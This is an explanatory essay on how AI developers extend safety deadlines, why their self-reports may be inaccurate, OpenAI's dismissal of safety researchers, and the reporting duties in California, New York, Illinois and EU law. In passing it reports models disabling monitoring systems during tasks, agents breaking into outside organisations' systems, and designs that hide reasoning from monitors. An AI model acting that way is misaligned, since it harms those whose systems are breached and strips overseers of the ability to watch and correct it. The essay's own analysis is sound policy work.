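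Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if safe development becomes impossible for Anthropic. The pause rule in the old RSP at least named a security standard without which training would stop, whereas the new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe.

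### Tests of a justified extension

Some extensions are reasonable, because a rushed safety measure can be worse than a late one. An extension is easier to justify if it adds little risk and outsiders can see what has changed. Five questions help judge whether an extension meets these conditions.

**Did the company give notice before the due date?** Early notice lets employees, customers and regulators object while the company can still change its plans. Anthropic used to promise to publish new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy before the changes took effect, but since version 3.0 it can publish them the same day.

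A company that extends a deadline should give a specific reason. "We needed more time" is true of every delay, but if a company says it needs six weeks to finish a secure computing cluster, people can check that claim later, at least in principle. The reason should also explain the length of the extension, because a problem that takes two weeks to fix does not justify a six-month delay.

Whether an extension is justified depends partly on what protects people in the meantime. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic could use interim measures only if they gave the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards. For example, it could block a model's answers in a dangerous field or store the weights on an isolated network. Holding back the product can serve the same purpose. Interim protection matters more as development speeds up. According to WPXI, METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic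 was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a three-month delay to a safeguard allows as much progress as a six-month delay did before.

**Is the original date still visible?** The pretraining delay does badly here, since Anthropic has given only the month of the original date.

**Has the company disclosed any cut in scope?** A company that delivers less at a later date has relaxed its commitment twice, and it should disclose the cut wherever it announces the new date. The web summary of March 2025 shows how a company can disclose a cut in one document while most readers see a different document.

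The longer evaluation interval of October 2024 is a useful case to try these on, because Anthropic explained it in some detail.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the due date? | No | Anthropic disclosed the late evaluations after finishing them |
| Specific reason? | Partly | Rushed elicitation explains why three months was too short, but not why six was right |
| Interim protection? | Partly | A fourfold increase in effective resources still requires a full evaluation, and the Responsible Scaling Officer can order one sooner |
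| Original interval visible? | Yes | The changelog gives the old interval, and the 2023 policy is still available |
| Any cut in scope declared? | Yes | The same revision loosened the testing methods, and the changelog lists the changes |

Anthropic was open about the change, and the three-day delay probably did no harm. The permanent extension is harder to defend. The company had shown that thorough tests need more than three months, but not that it had to give up fixed three-month checks altogether. It could have run a short set of tests every three months and the full evaluation every six. This would have given its teams the extra time and made a dangerous jump in a model's abilities less likely to go unnoticed for half a year.

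## What makes a developer's own report more or less accurate?

Outsiders judging a deadline extension depend mostly on what the developer tells them about its reasons and the state of the work. That report can be wrong because staff make honest mistakes, such as misjudging how much work remains. It can also be wrong because the company reports strategically, choosing what to publish and how to word it so that its record looks better than it is. The two causes can overlap, since people who want a project to succeed may sincerely accept weak evidence that it has.

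An error that harms the company is probably honest. Anthropic's mistyped deadline, for example, was earlier than the real one, so the company had nothing to gain from the mistake. Errors in a company's favour are harder to interpret. If they are honest, they should appear about as often in claims that outsiders can check as in claims they can't. If they appear mainly in claims the company expected nobody to check, it has probably been reporting strategically.

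### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks overran. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the "planning fallacy". Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* by asking 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses to predict how long they would need, then recording how long they took.

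| | Average days |
|---|---|
| Prediction if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| Prediction if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

The students took 64% longer than they had realistically predicted, and on average a week longer than their worst-case prediction. About 30% finished within the time they had realistically predicted. They had little reason to deceive the researchers, so a missed date alone is not evidence of dishonesty.

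Buehler and colleagues argue that people make this error because they imagine the steps that lead to completion and pay little attention to how earlier plans went wrong. In another of their experiments, students made more realistic predictions after the researchers had them connect their past experience to the task at hand. A developer that keeps a record of its original dates can use them to do the same when it sets its next target.

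Anthropic's record doesn't show consistent optimism about deadlines. It met its red-teaming goal early, and although it finished the first phase of its secure-environment project late, it says this was because it chose to do other work first.

The planning fallacy can explain a missed deadline, or a report that a project is on track when it isn't. It is a poor explanation for a false claim that the work is finished, because someone who underestimated how long a task would take, such as a student with a late thesis, still knows on the due date that it is unfinished.

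### Why readers can't treat silence as bad news

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable information and withholding the rest. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why it might fail. Suppose every developer has a score from 0 to 100 for its progress on safety, nobody can fake a score, and readers know that every developer has one. Developers with high scores publish them. Readers then assume that the others have low scores, so the best of those gain by publishing too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish, so readers can safely assume that a developer that doesn't publish has a bad score.

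The argument fails if readers don't know whether a company has any information to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyses this case. Readers then can't tell whether a developer that reports no score did badly or never ran the test, so a developer can hide a bad score by not reporting it.

Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that readers think there is a 50% chance that a given developer has measured its score. In a simple version of Dye's model, readers will estimate a silent developer's score at about 41, so a developer that knows its score is 35 looks better if it stays silent. If readers are 90% sure that the developer has a score, their estimate falls to about 24, and the same developer looks better if it publishes its score.

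Readers often can't tell whether an AI company has a result to withhold. When xAI released Grok 4, it did not answer a journalist who asked whether a safety report existed. A duty to report on a fixed list of subjects reduces this uncertainty, because readers know the company must at least have looked into each one.

The terms of an outside assessment can have a similar effect. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, began assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the assessment, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers will then know that OpenAI had something to confirm,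 though it may have refused for commercial reasons.

A dispute about OpenAI shows how long an omission can go unnoticed. On October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to the company about the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their letter cited press reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31. The omission fits the pattern of selective disclosure, but how serious it is depends partly on what Casar had asked.

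California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Inc. Russia, the lawsuit refers to at least 80 cyber incidents, most of which had not been public. OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, but the public could read a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face breach without learning how many other incidents there were. OpenAI rejects the accusation that it systematically neglected safety.

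### How penalties encourage easy or vague targets

A severe penalty for missing a target can make reports less accurate. In the early 2000s, the British government graded English health service organisations from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met a small number of targets. It publicly named the worst performers, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) found that reported waiting times fell dramatically, but that nobody had audited the data well enough to establish how much of the improvement was real.

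Some of the progress that health services reported against targets was not real. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and about a third of the services "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. One eye hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

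Bevan and Hood also describe a "ratchet effect", in which managers have a reason to hold back because they expect next year's target to rise with this year's performance. A developer that finishes a safety goal three months early might likewise expect the public to demand a harder one next time.

The English managers could not choose their targets, so those who wanted to avoid the penalty had to alter the figures or neglect whatever the government did not measure. AI developers write their own goals, so they have much easier options. They can pick a target they are sure to meet, or word it so loosely that nobody can show they missed it.

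Heavier penalties for missed goals make it more tempting to set easy ones. Suppose a company is choosing between an ambitious goal that it has a 60% chance of meeting and an easy one with a 95% chance. If the penalty for a miss is 10 units, the average penalty is 4 for the ambitious goal and 0.5 for the easy one. If the penalty is 30, the averages are 12 and 1.5. To be the better choice, the ambitious goal now has to be worth at least 10.5 units more to the company than the easy one, compared with 3.5 before.

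Anthropic said it had a related problem with its old Responsible Scaling Policy. The company itself decided when to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, but once it did, it had to add very costly safeguards or even pause. GovAI explains that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that thresholds had been crossed, which could have misled the public about the risk.

### When hiding a miss costs less than admitting it

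In a simple model, a company cares only about its own losses. Suppose it loses 10 units of reputation and business if it admits a missed target, and 30 if it is caught hiding the miss. If the chance of detection is *d*, it loses 30*d* on average by hiding the miss, so it will report the miss only when 30*d* is above 10, which means *d* is above one third.

| Chance of detection | Average cost of hiding | Cost of admitting | Cheaper choice |
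|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 10 | Hide |
| One third | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | Admit |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows which changes would help. Doubling the penalty for being caught to 60 lowers the threshold from one third to one sixth. Halving the penalty for admitting a miss to 5 has the same effect and also makes ambitious targets less risky. The public can therefore encourage accurate reports by being lenient with companies that promptly admit a miss and harsh with those that conceal one.

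How long a manager expects to stay also affects whether they admit a miss. If the chance of detecting a hidden miss is 10% in each quarter, it is 19% over six months and 34% over a year. A manager who expects to leave in six months would do better to hide the miss, but one who expects to stay for more than a year would do better to admit it.

The model treats a company as one person who knows all the facts, but the executives who approve a report may never have heard about the miss. It also leaves out the many employees who want to tell the truth whatever the consequences, and the harm to people who may go on relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist. Finally, it includes only two choices, when in practice a company can describe a partial result as progress, which conceals the miss without making a false statement that someone could catch.

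The cost of admission is also an assumption. If nobody cares about missed targets, it may be close to zero.

### What happened when companies missed emissions targets

Climate targets provide a much larger sample than AI safety commitments. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) covers 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020.

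| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| Abandoned the target without notice | 320 | 31% |

Targets that disappeared outnumbered known misses by more than three to one. Counting them lowers the success rate from 88% of companies with a known result to 61% of all companies that had set a target. Anthropic's retired goal for Claude's Constitution could likewise be counted or left out, although Anthropic announced the retirement, while these companies dropped their targets without saying so.

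The researchers found no significant change in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders after companies missed their targets. Yet media coverage and ratings had improved when the companies announced those targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face almost no consequences for missing it.

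The 88 companies that admitted failure faced little backlash. The 320 that kept quiet may have expected a worse reaction, or they may have thought that nobody would notice and that silence would spare them even a small one. The success rate may also overstate how well companies did, because the pandemic cut emissions in 2020 and probably helped some of them reach targets they would otherwise have missed.

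The chance of detection may be higher in AI than in emissions reporting, because journalists and watchdogs follow a handful of developers closely. But a goal such as a "highly secure" research environment lacks the established unit and accounting rules that emissions have. Outsiders may notice that a developer has stopped mentioning such a goal and still be unable to tell whether the developer met it.

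### Rivals and trade secrets

A developer that admits its safeguards are late may have to hold back a product while its rivals release theirs. Competition can therefore make an honest report far more damaging to the developer than the embarrassment alone would be. Anthropic reduced this risk to itself in February 2026 when it removed its rule to pause, because it can now report a high level of risk without having to stop. GovAI's researchers welcome the openness, but they expect a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead to get much less attention than a pause would have.

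Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some information from rivals. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff access to its systems much like an employee's, but it excludes some categories of information, including model architectures, because it considers the risk of leaks too high. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes the agreement.

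A model's architecture, or internal design, is also relevant to safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff read it to find out why a model misbehaved. OpenAI's researchers used such records to investigate the Hugging Face breach. A new design could let a model reason for longer while writing less of it down, which would make the model more capable and harder to monitor. Competitors and anyone assessing whether the developer's monitoring still works would both want to know about such a design.

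When a company withholds information from its report, readers can't tell whether it is protecting a secret or hiding a problem. The company can reduce this doubt by stating what kind of information it left out and how the omission affects its conclusions.

### Investors and the stock market

Anthropic registered its share sale on October 26, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in the 335-page document that new models could develop so quickly that it may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

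The State of AI argues that the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus differ from its earlier ones because the company can be liable for them. For years, warning about the dangers of AI had helped Anthropic stand out as the careful developer. In a prospectus, companies have a reason to list many risks, since leaving one out can be costly and including it does little harm. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

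Such a list reveals little about whether a particular safeguard is late, and it may not show how worried the company is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the same document as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. A long list of risks in mild language fits both readings.

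In the model's terms, a stock listing can raise the costs of both admitting and concealing a missed safety deadline. News of the delay may hurt the share price, and a false statement can bring legal penalties. Vague wording avoids much of both costs, so investors who want to know about delays would have to ask for dates.

### What a company can gain from candour

Companies also have reasons to report bad news, one of which is that their staff expect it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies are afraid their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and recruit talented people. Many staff joined because of a company's safety promises, so concealing a failure could hurt the company more with its staff than with outsiders.

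Admitting some failures also makes a developer's other claims more believable. Anthropic reported two shortfalls in its Constitution goal, which is evidence that it doesn't label everything a success. OpenAI has also published damaging facts, including two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while working on a task, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

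Favourable results need more context. According to Constantin's report, OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the events of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but a monitor that raised an alarm every hour would also have flagged it, so readers need the false alarm rate to interpret the result.

Candour can lose a company trust, at least at first. GovAI's researchers think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain promises it won't follow, but they also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it dropped the pause rule and explained why. A company that expects this reaction may prefer to leave a promise in place and hope it never has to act on it.

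### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Often only employees know that a report is misleading, so the chance of detection depends on whether they feel able to speak up. Two former OpenAI employees have described pressure on their work. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left in 2024, wrote that the company had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, complaining of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an "informal promotional entity" (TechBriefly, 2026). Both chose to leave, and their accounts concern research in general, not progress reports.

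Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was conducting an independent inquiry.

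The Wall Street Journal report traces the dismissals to a leak. On September 1, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had engaged for its inquiry. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

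| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and there was a further breach of trust that OpenAI has not described | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled; Korbak and Balesni believe their safety work was the reason |
| Contact with outsiders | The company had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason | Talking to METR was Korbak's job; Balesni had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
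| An executive's email | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI told Wang this was the reason; she had asked to lose the access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Safety concerns | It has never dismissed anyone for raising them | Staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be next |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. In its fullest reply, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private.

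Outsiders can't settle who is right. Wiblin thinks the reasons are weak and probably a pretext, because they differed from person to person even though the meetings were held at the same time. But one investigation can uncover different breaches by different people, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private or commercial information. Neither side can use the deleted messages to show what the researchers did or didn't send.

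The effect of the dismissals on later reports depends more on what OpenAI's remaining staff believe about the reason for them than on the true reason. In an open letter of October 8, the three wrote that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Wang later said she worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on. The three are in a dispute with the company, and no survey of its staff confirms their impressions.

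Even a modest effect could change a company's decision. Suppose that ten employees know about a hidden miss and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one reveals it is about 40%, above the model's threshold of one third, so the company would do better to admit the miss. If fear halves each person's chance to 2.5%, the combined chance falls to about 22%, and hiding the miss becomes the better choice for the company.

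The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other assessors. Mowshowitz argues that the assessors' access falls short of what Sam Altman had promised. Korbak wants companies to give their staff clear rules for dealing with auditors. Such rules would help OpenAI protect its secrets, and employees would know before talking to an auditor whether they could be fired for it.

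## What must developers report under the law?

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, the state can sue a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety policy or for misleading the public about how well it follows that policy. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that do not apply yet, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on December 2, 2026.

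| Law | In force in December 2026? | Main reports |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Public safety framework and model reports; confidential summaries for the state |
| New York: RAISE Act | No; starts January 1, 2027 | Public safety framework, filings with the state and incident reports |
| Illinois: SB 315 | No; starts January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit |
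| European Union: AI Act | Yes; duties since August 2, 2025, and full enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Documents for the EU's AI Office, most of them confidential |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text.

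A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It covers only certain kinds of contribution, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and protects unreleased model weights. The ten subjects do not include a timetable for future safeguards, so a company can comply without publishing any target dates.

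The law does set deadlines for reports.

| Duty | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework, and update it "as appropriate" | At least once a year | No report required unless the framework changes materially |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | The public |
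| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |

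SB 53 specifies when a model report is due, which the voluntary commitments left open. A covered developer that released a model before publishing its report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now miss the deadline on the day of release. Calling the release experimental would excuse the delay only if the developer had shared the model mainly so that others could develop or evaluate it, which is hard to argue for a product open to the public.

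The 30-day rule also improves on the Seoul commitments, which required companies to explain changes but set no deadline. However, the 30 days start when the company makes the change, so it can work under the revised framework for a month before anyone outside the company reads it. The company must justify the change, but the law doesn't set a standard for the justification or forbid changes that weaken the framework.

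The law requires companies to report few incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's bar for reporting as high. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A late safeguard does not count as an incident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.

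### False statements and penalties in California

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably cover a company's mistaken prediction in October that it would finish a safeguard by January, but it would not cover a claim in February that the safeguard was running if the company's engineers knew it wasn't.

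The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The law doesn't specify whether one long lapse counts as a single violation or as many, which could greatly change the total. If a company markets itself as careful, a court's finding that it misled the public might harm it far more than the fine.

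An early dispute shows that compliance can depend on how a company words its own framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the watchdog The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog argued that the model had reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity but lacked the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires at that level. OpenAI disagreed, admitting that the wording was "ambiguous" but saying it had clarified in the model's safety report that reaching the threshold alone did not require the extra safeguards.

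In such a case, a court would have to interpret wording that the company itself wrote. Clear wording would make a breach easier to prove, so SB 53 gives companies a legal reason, as well as the reputational one, to keep their frameworks vague.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report safety concerns or breaches of the law. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The developer may not retaliate if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the recipients, so the protection would not clearly cover a safety researcher who told METR about a hidden delay.

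### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. She had complained that the original imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act is closer to SB 53 and has the same revenue threshold. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and developers must file disclosures with the state, as Davis Polk (2026) explains.

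The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York is stricter than California in two respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules. Under SB 53, the rule-making power of California's Office of Emergency Services is much narrower and mainly lets it accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's.

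Illinois went further in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

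California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. They regulate who may carry out audits but do not require developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if the developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must:

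- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against attackers.

The second and fourth duties require more than reporting. A developer that described a serious risk fully and accurately but did nothing about it would satisfy much of SB 53, provided it had promised no more in its framework, but it would violate Article 55. However, the Act does not define how much mitigation is enough or set dates for particular safeguards.

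The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Meta announced that month that it would not sign.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to review their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The review must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them, which comes close to requiring companies to report unmet commitments. When a company updates its framework, it must add a changelog explaining how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

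Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market, though the full report can be slightly late if they send an interim one. They explain in the report why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, and must revise it if something materially undermines that explanation. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports have the same maximum interval.

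A company that signs the Code must estimate in its framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level. It doesn't have to give a date by which those safeguards will be ready. The AI Office can compare the estimate with what the company has built. The public usually can't, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

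The Code also requires signatories to stop developing, selling or using a model unless they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The American state laws have no such rule. Each company writes its own criteria for this decision, but the criteria must meet the Code's requirements, and the European Commission can challenge the result.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in full. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can also require the developer to add safeguards. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

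The Commission can also make a company's offer to add safeguards binding if the company makes it during discussions about a systemic risk. A promise to finish a monitoring system by June, for example, would then become a legal obligation, and the company could not extend the deadline by editing a web page.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A developer can also face legal trouble over a promise made outside any framework. US federal law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and it matters to their choices. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that messages would disappear.

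Applying this to safety targets is harder because a target describes what a company hopes to do, while Snapchat described how its product worked. Missing a target doesn't make the original statement a lie, especially if the company called its goals non-binding, as Anthropic does. A case would be stronger if the company never intended to meet the date, or kept advertising a safeguard it had already postponed. The FTC would also have to show that the safeguard mattered to consumers, which is easier for a filter that protects children than for a system that guards model weights.

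The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The New York Post, which first reported the investigation, said it had been under way for months.

In mid-October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who said the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and content about privacy policies. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The source also said the agency planned to seek testimony from top executives.

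Little else about the inquiry is public. As of October 1, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations, Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Nothing in these reports indicates that the inquiry specifically concerns missed safety deadlines.

States can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. Florida has accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight state attorneys general filed another consumer-protection suit against OpenAI in October, Engadget reports. These are allegations. Because such suits come after the event, they don't tell customers about a current delay, though they may deter a company from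 hiding its next one.

### A safeguard postponed by four months

Suppose a large developer has promised that by January 31, 2027, it will finish a system that detects attempts to steal its model weights. On December 10, 2026, it postpones the deadline to May 31. It already sells its best model in the United States and Europe, and it has signed the EU's Code. What it must report depends on where it published the original deadline.

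| Law | Date is in the legal safety framework | Date is only on a separate page of goals |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish the changed framework and a justification by January 9, if the change is material | No notice of the delay; no misleading claims about the safeguard |
| New York | Follow the framework from January 1, by which time it has the new date | No specific notice of the delay |
| Illinois | Nothing, because the framework duty starts in 2028 | Nothing |
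| EU, as a signatory of the Code | Give the AI Office the new framework and changelog by December 17 | No framework update |
| EU, in either case | Revise the Model Report if the delay materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable | The same |
| FTC | No report due | No report due |

The duties in the second column are much lighter, and a developer can choose them in advance. A company could keep its legal document general and put its ambitious target dates on another page, just as OpenAI keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. Lawyers could argue about whether that page is part of the framework, but a company that labels its goals as non-binding could cite that label in its defense.

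California might still learn of the delay confidentially. If the developer assesses how the missing system affects the risk from its own use of its models, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment. The summary could be due up to three months later, or on another reasonable schedule the developer has chosen.

If the framework includes the deadline, a developer that misses it without first changing the framework has failed to comply, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can avoid this breach by changing the date before it passes. With a January 31 deadline, for example, it could change the framework on January 30 and publish the new version on March 1. The public would then learn of the delay 29 days after the original deadline.

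SB 53 does not define a "material" modification, which leaves further room for judgement. Extending the deadline for an important protection against theft by four months would probably qualify. A developer that instead extended it by three weeks, six times in a row, might argue that no single extension was material, even though the total delay would be slightly longer than four months.

None of the three state laws prohibits the postponement itself. California's attorney general could enforce the old date until the company changed it, but could not stop the company from changing it. In the EU, the developer would have to assess whether the risk of theft was still acceptable without the system. If its Model Report had relied on the system being ready in January, the developer would need an equally convincing case that the risk was acceptable for the next four months, perhaps by restricting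 access to the weights. If it could not make that case, the Code would require it to fix the problem before continuing, and the Commission could demand protection sooner than May 31. A developer with other strong defences could lawfully postpone the system in the EU too.

### Who chooses the targets

The example mostly supports a common criticism of these laws, that they set when a company must report but let it choose what it has to achieve. The criticism is largely accurate for the state laws, though developers also have some control over the timing. A model report is due when the company decides to launch, notice of a changed framework is due after the company decides to change it, and the confidential summaries can follow the company's own schedule.

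The criticism is less accurate for Europe, where developers must mitigate systemic risks whether or not they promised to. They still propose the methods and the acceptable level of risk, but the Commission can reject what they propose. How much this adds in practice depends on how often the Commission is willing to do so.

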